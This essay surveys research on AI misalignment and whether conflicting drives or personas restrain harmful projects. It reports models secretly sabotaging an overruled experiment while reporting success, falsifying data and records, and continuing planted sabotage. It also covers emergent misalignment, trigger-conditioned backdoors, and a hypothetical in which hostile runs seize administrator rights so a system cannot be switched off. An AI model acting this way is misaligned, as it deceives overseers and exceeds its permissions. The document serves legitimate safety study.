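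Newer models also do better. In 150 simulated runs of a task with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was a simulation, which makes the figures hard to interpret. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment, by contrast, the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

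### Setting a task against a model's values

The incidents were accidents, so nobody chose the conflict or controlled its strength. Li, Fung and colleagues did both in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), using 40 scenarios that give an agent a performance target and rules it must respect. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and needs 50 eligible people a day. The database contains 30 who qualify and 25 whose lab results are slightly too high. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the records. One model, MiniMax M2.7, decided without evidence that the 25 results were data entry errors and overwrote them all.

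Each scenario came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target attractive. A panel of four models scored each run for severity, except that no model scored its own runs. In the updated results for twelve models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most of the models.

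Li and colleagues then asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own runs. Eleven models had broken the rules, in 298 runs altogether, and they condemned their own conduct in 247 of those runs (83%). Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of the violations. But the judgments don't show that a drive to obey the rules was outvoted during the runs, because a model that condemns an act afterwards, when it has no target to meet, may not have weighed the matter at the time.

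The setting also affected how often models falsified results. In two scenarios that called for almost the same statistical work, they did so in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. So large a gap is hard to explain if models give fixed weights to "finish the task" and "be honest".

A model's trained values can also override its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve programming jobs in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One such instruction was to save time by skipping a security check. In some runs, the researchers also left comments in the code supporting the opposite value. They tested three models, with ten runs for each condition.

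When comments urged security, GPT-5 mini at first obeyed the instruction to skip the check, but by the ninth job was violating it in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom broke an instruction without such pressure, but it drifted towards privacy and security in two of the three experiments when the comments pushed it that way. Drift away from privacy or security was rare in both models. But Grok Code Fast 1, when told to protect personal data, followed comments that asked for fuller records instead.

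In both this case and the Mythos 5 incident, the drive that prevailed was the one that kept being reinforced. The coding agents met new arguments for security at job after job, and their values gained influence as the run went on. Mythos 5 saw mostly its own work on the task, and its values lost influence. The two results therefore need not conflict, even though the first looks like an exception to the momentum effect. If this explanation is right, an objection that a model registers only once, early in a long project, will tend to fade.

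A drive that objects to a plan may not side with the humans in charge. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI company as research assistants. The assistant had already objected to an upcoming training experiment on AI welfare grounds, and managers had overruled the objection. Each of twelve models went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. The other eleven models each interfered in 2 to 13 runs and nearly always told the team.

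In one transcript Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would probably restart it, so it made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It used deception to get round the fourth condition for restraint, that others cannot simply start again. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But they show that a model's objections can be strong enough to halt a project it has orders to carry out.

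A veto can also come too late to protect much. In another of these scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked for a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. The model sent misleading notices to eleven investors, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes.

None of these studies shows the rule by which a model combines its drives. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) comes closest, although it tested only one fairly old model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Jaipersaud and Creager had the model compare 14 goals, from avoiding a short delay to preventing many deaths, two at a time, and did the same with 18 harmful acts. These comparisons gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity.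 They then paired every goal with every harm, making 252 conflicts in which the model could save the goal only by doing the harm, and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer.

A formula that adds a multiple of the goal's importance and subtracts a multiple of the harm's severity predicted 56% of the variation in conflicts it had not been fitted to. Letting a goal's effect depend on the harm it was paired with raised this to only 59%, as did adding a separate adjustment for each category of harm, such as deception. These results look more like a weighted sum than a veto, because the goal should have stopped mattering for any kind of harm that was off limits. Much of the variation remains unexplained, so there could still be a few firm prohibitions that the formula misses.

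A weighted sum is a poor basis for restraint in an AI that regards its project as supremely important, because a sufficiently important goal can count for more than any harm included in the sum.

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested what happens after the choice. They inserted a one-word answer into the transcript as though the model had given it, then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time when the inserted answer chose harm, and about 3% of the time when it refused. It almost always followed the inserted decision, even one it would seldom have made itself. Though the test was short, this closely resembles the behavior of Mythos 5, which kept to its plan long after the evidence had turned against it.

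Finally, they put 94 of the conflicts into a simulated office mailbox, where the model had to act through software tools. The model committed the harmful act in 45% of runs when the messages were open and the prompt stated that only this act would save the goal. The rate was 25% when the model had to work out for itself which act would save the goal, and 3% when it also had to find the relevant messages.

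In 84% of those runs, the model neither committed the harmful act nor refused, usually without having settled the conflict. An evaluator who saw only the 3% might wrongly conclude that the model's scruples had stopped it. A more capable model would presumably find the messages and understand the choice more often, and the outcome would then depend on its drives.

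## Whether a divided AI would settle its own conflicts

The example of Drives X and Y assumed that the two drives don't bargain. If they can, a veto that keeps an AI out of a harmful campaign may not last, because the drive that holds the veto might trade it for something that satisfies that drive more. Training could produce the same result without a literal negotiation, and so could an AI that edited its own goals.

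### Trading vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that a committee whose members have vetoes can keep its incomplete preferences without being worse off for it. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, retracts that claim. Its example is John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
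|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David sometimes get a chance to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto the swap. Both would accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni. But John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would lower his score from 2 to 1, and David blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his from 3 to 2. Wentworth and Lorell propose that each man give up his veto in return for the other doing the same. The pair would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, as a single agent might.

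Whether both men gain depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that over 100 occasions, the pair has a mushroom pizza 40 times, an anchovy pizza 40 times and a pepperoni pizza 20 times. They are offered anchovy for 10 of the mushroom pizzas and pepperoni for 30 of the anchovy pizzas.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
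| Both give them up | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| John gives his up, David has a one-in-three chance of doing so | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

If both men give up their vetoes, David loses, because they give up anchovy pizzas more often than they gain them. They can fix this by holding a random draw when they sign the contract to decide whether David has to drop his veto. If the chance that he has to is one in three, they gain as many anchovy pizzas as they give up on average, so the average number of anchovy pizzas stays at 40. The only net change, on average, is that ten mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, which both men prefer.

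The same method works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a committee always has a reason to sign another contract until a single utility function describes its choices. They conclude that subagents tend to merge into one maximiser.

Whether the merged agent would pursue a harmful project depends on the terms the drives agree on. Drives X and Y, as described so far, have nothing to trade, since X gains from the campaign and Y only loses. But suppose the campaign benefits X by 5 and harms Y by 2, and Y wants a precaution in some other matter that would benefit Y by 5 and harm X by 2. If each drive can veto what harms it, neither goes ahead. If each gives up one veto, both go ahead, each drive gains 3 overall, and the campaign begins. If the campaign harmed Y by 9 instead, the precaution would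 not make up for it and Y would refuse. Bargaining could therefore overcome a mild objection but leave a strong one in place.

Wentworth and Lorell offer their argument as a sketch and admit several gaps. Their subagents are too short-sighted to accept a worse pizza in the hope of trading it for a better one, but far-sighted enough to sign contracts about the future. This combination makes sense if, for example, a designer or a training process arranges their preferences beforehand. The subagents may also disagree about which offers are coming, in which case no odds may suit them both, although they could perhaps bet against each other or buy insurance. When many contracts are possible, they may fail to agree on one.

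Real markets suggest how serious these obstacles are. If traders always signed every contract that benefited them all, a market would behave like a single agent, and most economists deny that it does. Wentworth and Lorell take this to mean that someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. It could equally mean that such contracts are hard to arrange, even with lawyers and courts to enforce them. Nobody has shown that a drive in a language model can make a binding promise, so training seems more likely than contracts to remove the drives' vetoes.

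### Money pumps and preferential gaps

The contract argument is one of several coherence arguments, which hold that inconsistency harms an agent and that capable agents will therefore get rid of it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a well-known version. The standard illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one even though together they leave it worse off.

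The research group AI Impacts gives a simple case in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay a little for each improvement. Suppose it starts with an apple and a dollar and pays five cents a swap. It buys a quince, then a pear, then an apple, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and 85 cents. After twenty swaps it has no money and a pear, which it likes less than the original apple. An AI that kept starting and abandoning a campaign as different drives took control would waste its resources in much the same way.

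A committee with vetoes has gaps in its preferences but no such cycle. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that nobody has proved that gaps lead to losses. The most cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's choices fit expected utility maximisation if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness, which rules out gaps. It doesn't cover what happens to agents that fail the conditions. The Complete Class Theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness.

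Thornley tells a gap from indifference by making one of the options slightly better. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. A person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. That person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar for nothing.

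However, these preferences don't force the person to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. The person has turned down the egg with the dollar, so under this policy they keep the album. If an agent knows which trades are coming, can work out what it would do later, and has strict preferences that aren't circular, the policy never requires it to act against those preferences.

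This prevents sure losses, but Wentworth and Lorell are concerned with missed gains. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) covers both. Its agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. From the plans it finds acceptable at the time, it picks any that was not clearly worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty and without filling the gaps in its preferences.

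He also considers whether the agent's past choices might gradually close the gaps, a process he calls trammelling. He finds that past choices do not close them if no new options appear. If new options do appear, some gaps may close in practice, but never all of them, as long as the options fall into classes that the agent can't compare with one another.

In a reply to Petersen's post, a critic objects that this solves the problem only by definition, because from the first step of its chosen plan, the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen's example is a mule that can't rank hay against water. An onlooker can't predict which one it will walk to, but can tell once it sets off. Petersen thinks this is harmless because the mule could have chosen either one at the outset. The critic worries about an AI that arbitrarily chooses to keep its shutdown button from being pressed,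 and from then on resists anyone who tries to press it.

On the question of restraint, the critic's argument is stronger, as Drives X and Y show. With a plain veto, their disagreement kept the AI from starting the campaign. Petersen's rule gives no special weight to the present state of affairs, so it permits the AI either to stay out or to start. It rules out only starting and then giving up, because both drives would have preferred staying out to that. Thornley's policy rules this out for the same reason. An AI that protected itself from losses in this way might start the campaign, and if it did, it would not give up.

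By the same standard, the late colonial powers chose badly. France fought a long war in Algeria and lost the territory anyway, and probably few French people thought that was better than leaving at the start. A government that had foreseen its own divisions would have left early or resolved to stay. Restraint that comes from abandoning a project therefore depends partly on poor foresight, and should become rarer as AIs get better at predicting their own behavior. Stopping because of new information is an exception. An AI could plan from the beginning to stop if the campaign turned out to use more resources than some limit, and stopping for that reason would break neither rule.

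### How strong the pressure is

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that coherence rules out no behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Its behaviour is coherent if its utility function gives 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to everything else. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump if he wanted a holiday. Even a proof that advanced AI will maximise some utility function would not show that it will pursue anything dangerous.

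Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but argues that coherence still makes some behaviour more likely. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a system with real internal conflicts has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it did.

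Another of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighed the two differently at each step, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

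Grace expects that an AI that removed such conflicts would usually want much the same things as before and pursue them more forcefully. Conflicting goals waste effort, as when a company goes through three chief executives with different plans and keeps reversing its decisions. Whether the AI would still be restrained then depends largely on which drive prevails. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), likewise suggests that working out an advanced AI's likely goals is sometimes more important than modelling how it makes decisions.

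No one knows how quickly a divided AI would settle its conflicts. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and, as Grace points out, still haven't. AI Impacts lists four conditions an agent must meet before it will reform itself: it must detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. A deployed language model generally fails the last condition because it can't alter its own weights. Its developers can, however, and Grace counts their choices and competition between systems as further sources of pressure toward consistency.

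Even an agent that meets all four conditions might decide that a conflict isn't worth repairing, since the pressure to repair it depends on how much work the repair would take. Suppose a conflict between two drives wastes 20 hours of computing on each project, and finding and removing it would take 500 hours. With ten projects ahead, the AI should leave the conflict in place, because it will waste only 200 hours. With a hundred projects ahead, removing it would save 1,500 hours overall. On this reasoning, a very capable system could stay inconsistent in many small ways. But a campaign to take control of a society would be long enough for the waste to add up, so the conflicts that hindered it would be among the first worth fixing.

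An AI that tries to repair its conflicting preferences can also fail. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently, so it decides to value them the same as pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to both oranges and pears, and pears to apples, which is still a cycle. Grace guesses that such useless corrections are rarer than useful ones, but she doesn't know.

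Grace also doubts that developers need very consistent systems. A machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north" might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy houses or to improve itself. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents. She thinks buyers might prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. If so, much useful AI would be under little pressure to settle its conflicts.

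This forecast was reasonable in 2022, but it doesn't fit the agents developers have built since very well. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations during security tests were looking for unforeseen ways to finish a task, which Grace did not expect of a weak pseudo-agent. Yet they were still far from maximising a single utility function. A system can evidently be inventive and persistent about one job before it has settled its conflicts in general.

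### Whether models' preferences are becoming more consistent

If larger models had more consistent preferences, that would suggest that models' internal conflicts settle as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported this trend in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, and presented each pair in both orders.

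The researchers used the model's answers to estimate an average utility for each outcome and a spread around it, then checked how well these numbers predicted the model's other choices. The predictions were steadily more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

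Compared with smaller models, larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. An AI with this attitude might resist having its conflicts trained away, and might also hesitate to remove them itself.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later found similar regularity. It fitted utilities for seven newer models in four subject areas, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

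Some of the increase in consistency with scale probably has little to do with values. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose whichever option came first. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did so less, and GPT-4o hardly at all. A model that picks by position contradicts itself whenever the order changes, so losing that habit will make it look more consistent whether or not it has settled any conflict.

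Forced choices also hide gaps in a model's preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked about their preferences directly, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some of these answers may express indifference, and others an inability to rank the options. A method that accepts only "A" or "B" will report a complete set of preferences where the model might not have one.

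In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test, similar to Thornley's trick with the extra dollar. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks, 100 sets of seven remained. The model being tested chose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should choose a stronger version over a given statement at least as often as a weaker one. The test counts how many of the 3,000 combinations of set and statement meet this standard across all seven versions.

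| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The full-size model did worse than the Mini version in both conditions, so consistency did not always rise with scale. Letting the models reason before they answered helped more than making them bigger. The test is strict because a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure, and these percentages can't be compared directly with Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rates. But they show that a model can rank fixed options consistently without applying that ranking reliably to slightly different ones. AI agents usually reason at length before they act, so inconsistency may restrain them less than the results without reasoning suggest.

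Preferences about time seem even less settled. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted future money along a smooth curve, but they excluded models without consistent curves from that analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models with 960 prompts each, varying the wording, order, delays and sums of money, and concluded that the models lack stable time preferences. A long campaign requires an agent to keep making sacrifices now for later gains, so this instability could matter more for restraint than cyclic preferences among unrelated outcomes.

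None of these results shows whether the remaining inconsistency comes from rival drives or from noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to separate the two. They gave seven open-weight models repeated choices between jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found that in nearly all cases, no single ranking with random noise added could account for the overall pattern, even when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed.

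A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". For the car dilemmas, they estimated about 4.9 rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.9 in Qwen 3.6 35B and one in Gemma 4 31B, compared with 2.6 among human respondents. For the jokes, however, they estimated about three in Gemma 4 31B, so a model with a single ranking on one subject may have several on another.

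The rankings need not be rival values. It took nearly five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, a question of fact rather than value. Even if some rankings do correspond to drives, the fitted mixture draws one at random for each answer, and that ranking alone decides it. This is closer to drives taking turns than to drives that can veto each other, so a ranking that opposed a harmful project could not block it when another ranking was drawn.

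## Personas that change with the context

Personas take turns, like the rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted. A language model usually speaks as one character at a time, and the context largely determines which one. A harmful project might therefore appeal to one character and not to the next. Whether this restrains the model depends on what the next character can do about the project.

### How a model comes to have many characters

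*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains where the characters come from. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict documents. These documents have authors, and many have characters, so predicting them well requires modelling people. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. By the end of pretraining, it can imitate a huge range of real people, fictional characters and machines.

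Next, in post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reward the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly refines the model's representation of one character, the Assistant, and makes that character the default.

A model can still play other characters after post-training. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a few words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this. The goal more likely came from stories about AI takeover.

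As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues showed that traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up correspond to directions in these numbers, which they called persona vectors. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Starting from a description of a trait, an automated procedure collects the model's activations for responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If one of the numbers averages 5 in the evil responses and 1 in the others, the "evil" vector has a 4 in that position. Adding some of the vector to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting some weakens it. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, instructions and examples in the prompt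 all move a model along these directions.

A model's default character, the Assistant, is only loosely fixed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the Assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their inner workings.

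The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's current persona depends more on the latest message than on its previous persona. If so, a hostile persona could not keep a long project going unless something in the context kept bringing it back. Not every departure from the Assistant is dangerous. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

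Personas may not be the only things in a model that pursue goals. Marks and colleagues describe a "router" view, in which training might also create a simple mechanism for choosing personas. For example, if developers trained a model to keep users talking, the mechanism could switch to whichever persona would hold the user's attention, even if no persona had that goal. The mechanism would keep pursuing the goal through every change of persona. Marks and colleagues think such a mechanism would be crude, and they don't know whether current models have one.

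A persona's preferences can also influence text it isn't speaking. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless probability problem and a harmful request. The model made the coin land on the harmless problem 88% of the time and on the harmful request 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favour the side that led to the task it preferred, whereas the same model before post-training gave each side a probability of about 50%. The Assistant may therefore have some influence even when another character is speaking, but the experiment doesn't show that it could block a project.

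### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. They had further trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for simple code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the models about other things, such as what they wished for or what to do when bored. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the trained model praised the Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user poison her husband.

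After extra training, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group. Without that training, it almost never did. When asked, the trained model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about his work with Betley, Evans reports three comparisons that help explain the result. Training on secure code caused no misalignment. Training on the same flawed code caused essentially none if the user had asked for flaws for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. And the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model that had simply learned to comply with them. The flawed code therefore seems to matter because of what it implies about the person who wrote it. A programmer who slips security holes into a beginner's code is probably malicious, while one who supplies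 them to a teacher is being helpful. Marks and colleagues think that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies features inside GPT-4o that help control misalignment. The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's activations into about 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers. The feature with the most control over misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad answers. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote in their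 chain of thought that they should answer as a "bad boy" persona.

The new character varies with the training data and the question, and it can be largely reversed with little training. Several of the other important features concern sarcasm, and different training sets activated different mixtures of them. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict where it would appear. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment almost to zero by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code.

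Evans told Quanta that such models are "not coherent" because they sometimes answer the same question well and sometimes maliciously. This incoherence may partly reflect the training data, since models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice were more coherent and gave malicious answers about 40% of the time.

### Characters that appear on cue

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. The broader misalignment then appeared only when the trigger was present. Evans suggests this is because the training data also included good behaviour, so the model had to confine the bad character to prompts with the trigger. When every training example shows bad behaviour, nothing discourages the model from becoming worse in general.

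A model's persona can change with the context even if nobody plants a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it had to answer inside a template that looked like code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models had learned "conditional personas".

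Adding 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not entirely remove the conditional persona. Misaligned answers were rare, but they made up 0.41% of answers with the code template, about ten times the rate without it.

Personas that change with the context may fail to restrain each other, because the project itself may determine which one is active. Suppose writing code brings out a hostile persona and everything else brings out a benign one. Every run that works on a harmful coding project will then be hostile, while the benign persona handles only other tasks, such as recipes and travel plans. The model's personas have conflicting goals, but none of the runs working on the project will oppose it. For one persona to restrain another, something other than the project has to determine which of them is active, so that both sometimes work on it.

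### One project, many runs

Suppose a company has an AI system maintain its servers through a long series of short runs. Each run reads a shared file of notes, does a job, and adds to the notes. In some contexts the model takes on a hostile persona whose goal is to make the system impossible to switch off, while the other runs are benign. Reaching that goal takes administrator rights on ten servers, and each hostile run can get them on only one.

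A benign run that is busy repairing a printer may never notice the project, and another may read the notes and decline to help. In both cases the project only pauses, because the next hostile run can carry on from the same place.

A benign run can also unintentionally help a hostile one. For example, a hostile run might write in the notes, "Next: get administrator rights on server 7 for maintenance." A conscientious assistant would do this because it looks like an ordinary chore.

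A benign run can set the project back only if it recognises what the rights are for, objects to that purpose, and is able to give the rights up. It can halt the project only if it also prevents later hostile runs from restarting it, perhaps by locking the accounts. These are the four conditions for restraint, applied to runs that have no direct contact with each other. If the run warns the company's staff and they shut the system down, people outside the AI have stopped the project, although they would not have known about it without the division inside the AI.

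The table shows how much the benign runs' behaviour matters if each run's persona is random. The first three rows give the average number of runs the project takes to finish. The last row gives the project's chance of ever finishing.

| What the benign runs do | Half of all runs are hostile | One run in ten is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None affects the project | 20 runs | 100 runs |
| One in five completes a step unknowingly | 17 runs | 36 runs |
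| One in five undoes a step | 24 runs | About 9,900 runs |
| One in fifty halts the project for good | 82% chance | 19% chance |

Occasional help or resistance from benign runs greatly affects how long the project takes when hostile runs are rare, but makes little difference when half the runs are hostile. If one run in ten is hostile, it moves the project forward one step. If a fifth of the nine benign runs each undo a step, the project loses almost two steps for each one it gains, and can finish only through an extraordinary streak of luck. If the same fifth unknowingly help instead, they contribute most of the project's progress.

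The last row assumes that each benign run judges the project independently. But the runs share the same weights and read much the same notes, so if one misses the danger, the others probably will too. Suppose the danger is obvious to every benign run in 2% of such projects and to none of them in the other 98%. The chance of finishing is then about 98% in both columns.

### What models do with another run's project

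*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real test of this example. It used two sessions linked by a memory. In the first, a model prompted to be misaligned could save notes but could not act on its goal. The second session had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task, and the ability to carry out the goal. The test covered 20 scenarios, usually with the same model in both sessions.

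The second session carried out the misaligned goal in 58% of runs when the first session's prompt stated the goal outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the model valued. It never took the harmful action when the first session had no misaligned prompt, so the benign sessions were doing things they would not have done by themselves, like the run that fetches the rights to server 7. The rates depend both on whether the first session left a suitable note and on whether the second followed it, so the remaining runs were not all refusals.

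The benign sessions were somewhat better at resisting more harmful projects. Among runs with an explicit goal, 48% succeeded in the clearly harmful scenarios and 68% in scenarios where the action was undesirable but less obviously wrong.

Das and colleagues also took ten cases and inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. These sessions could add notes but not delete any. Several of the goals survived all 100, so a long series of benign sessions had only paused those projects. The three goals that did not survive were the most harmful of the ten. In one of these cases, the eleventh session added a warning that the instruction was malicious and should not be attempted, and the project ended there. So a benign session can halt a project by leaving a note, at least when the harm is plain. But no misaligned session came after the warning, and one might have ignored it and restarted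 the project.

A run can also start with another run's work as part of its own history. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a test in which a separate model wrote the beginning of an attempt to sabotage safety research, including the reasoning behind it, and the tested model took over from there. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

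None of these models started sabotage without such a history, but three were sometimes willing to continue it, much as Drives X and Y were under a mutual veto. The low rates are encouraging, although a model that doesn't continue sabotage has not necessarily repaired it. UK AISI also found that all four models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave differently outside a test.

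In both experiments, the researchers supplied the misaligned part themselves, with a prompt or a ready-made history. There is no known test in which a model switched personas on its own during a shared project and one persona reported, undid or continued another's work. It is therefore unknown how often a benign persona would come across a hostile one's work, or whether the hostile persona would later resume it.

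There is better evidence that one persona can have access to information that another conceals. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. They added a second, "honest" persona using a small set of extra weights that they could switch on and off. After the main persona answered, they switched on the honest one and asked it to review the answer.

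The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited the flaws and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. The model without this persona admitted to none of the exploits. An ordinary Llama model, which had never learned about the flaws, caught 46.1%, so the honest persona probably drew on knowledge it shared with the main persona.

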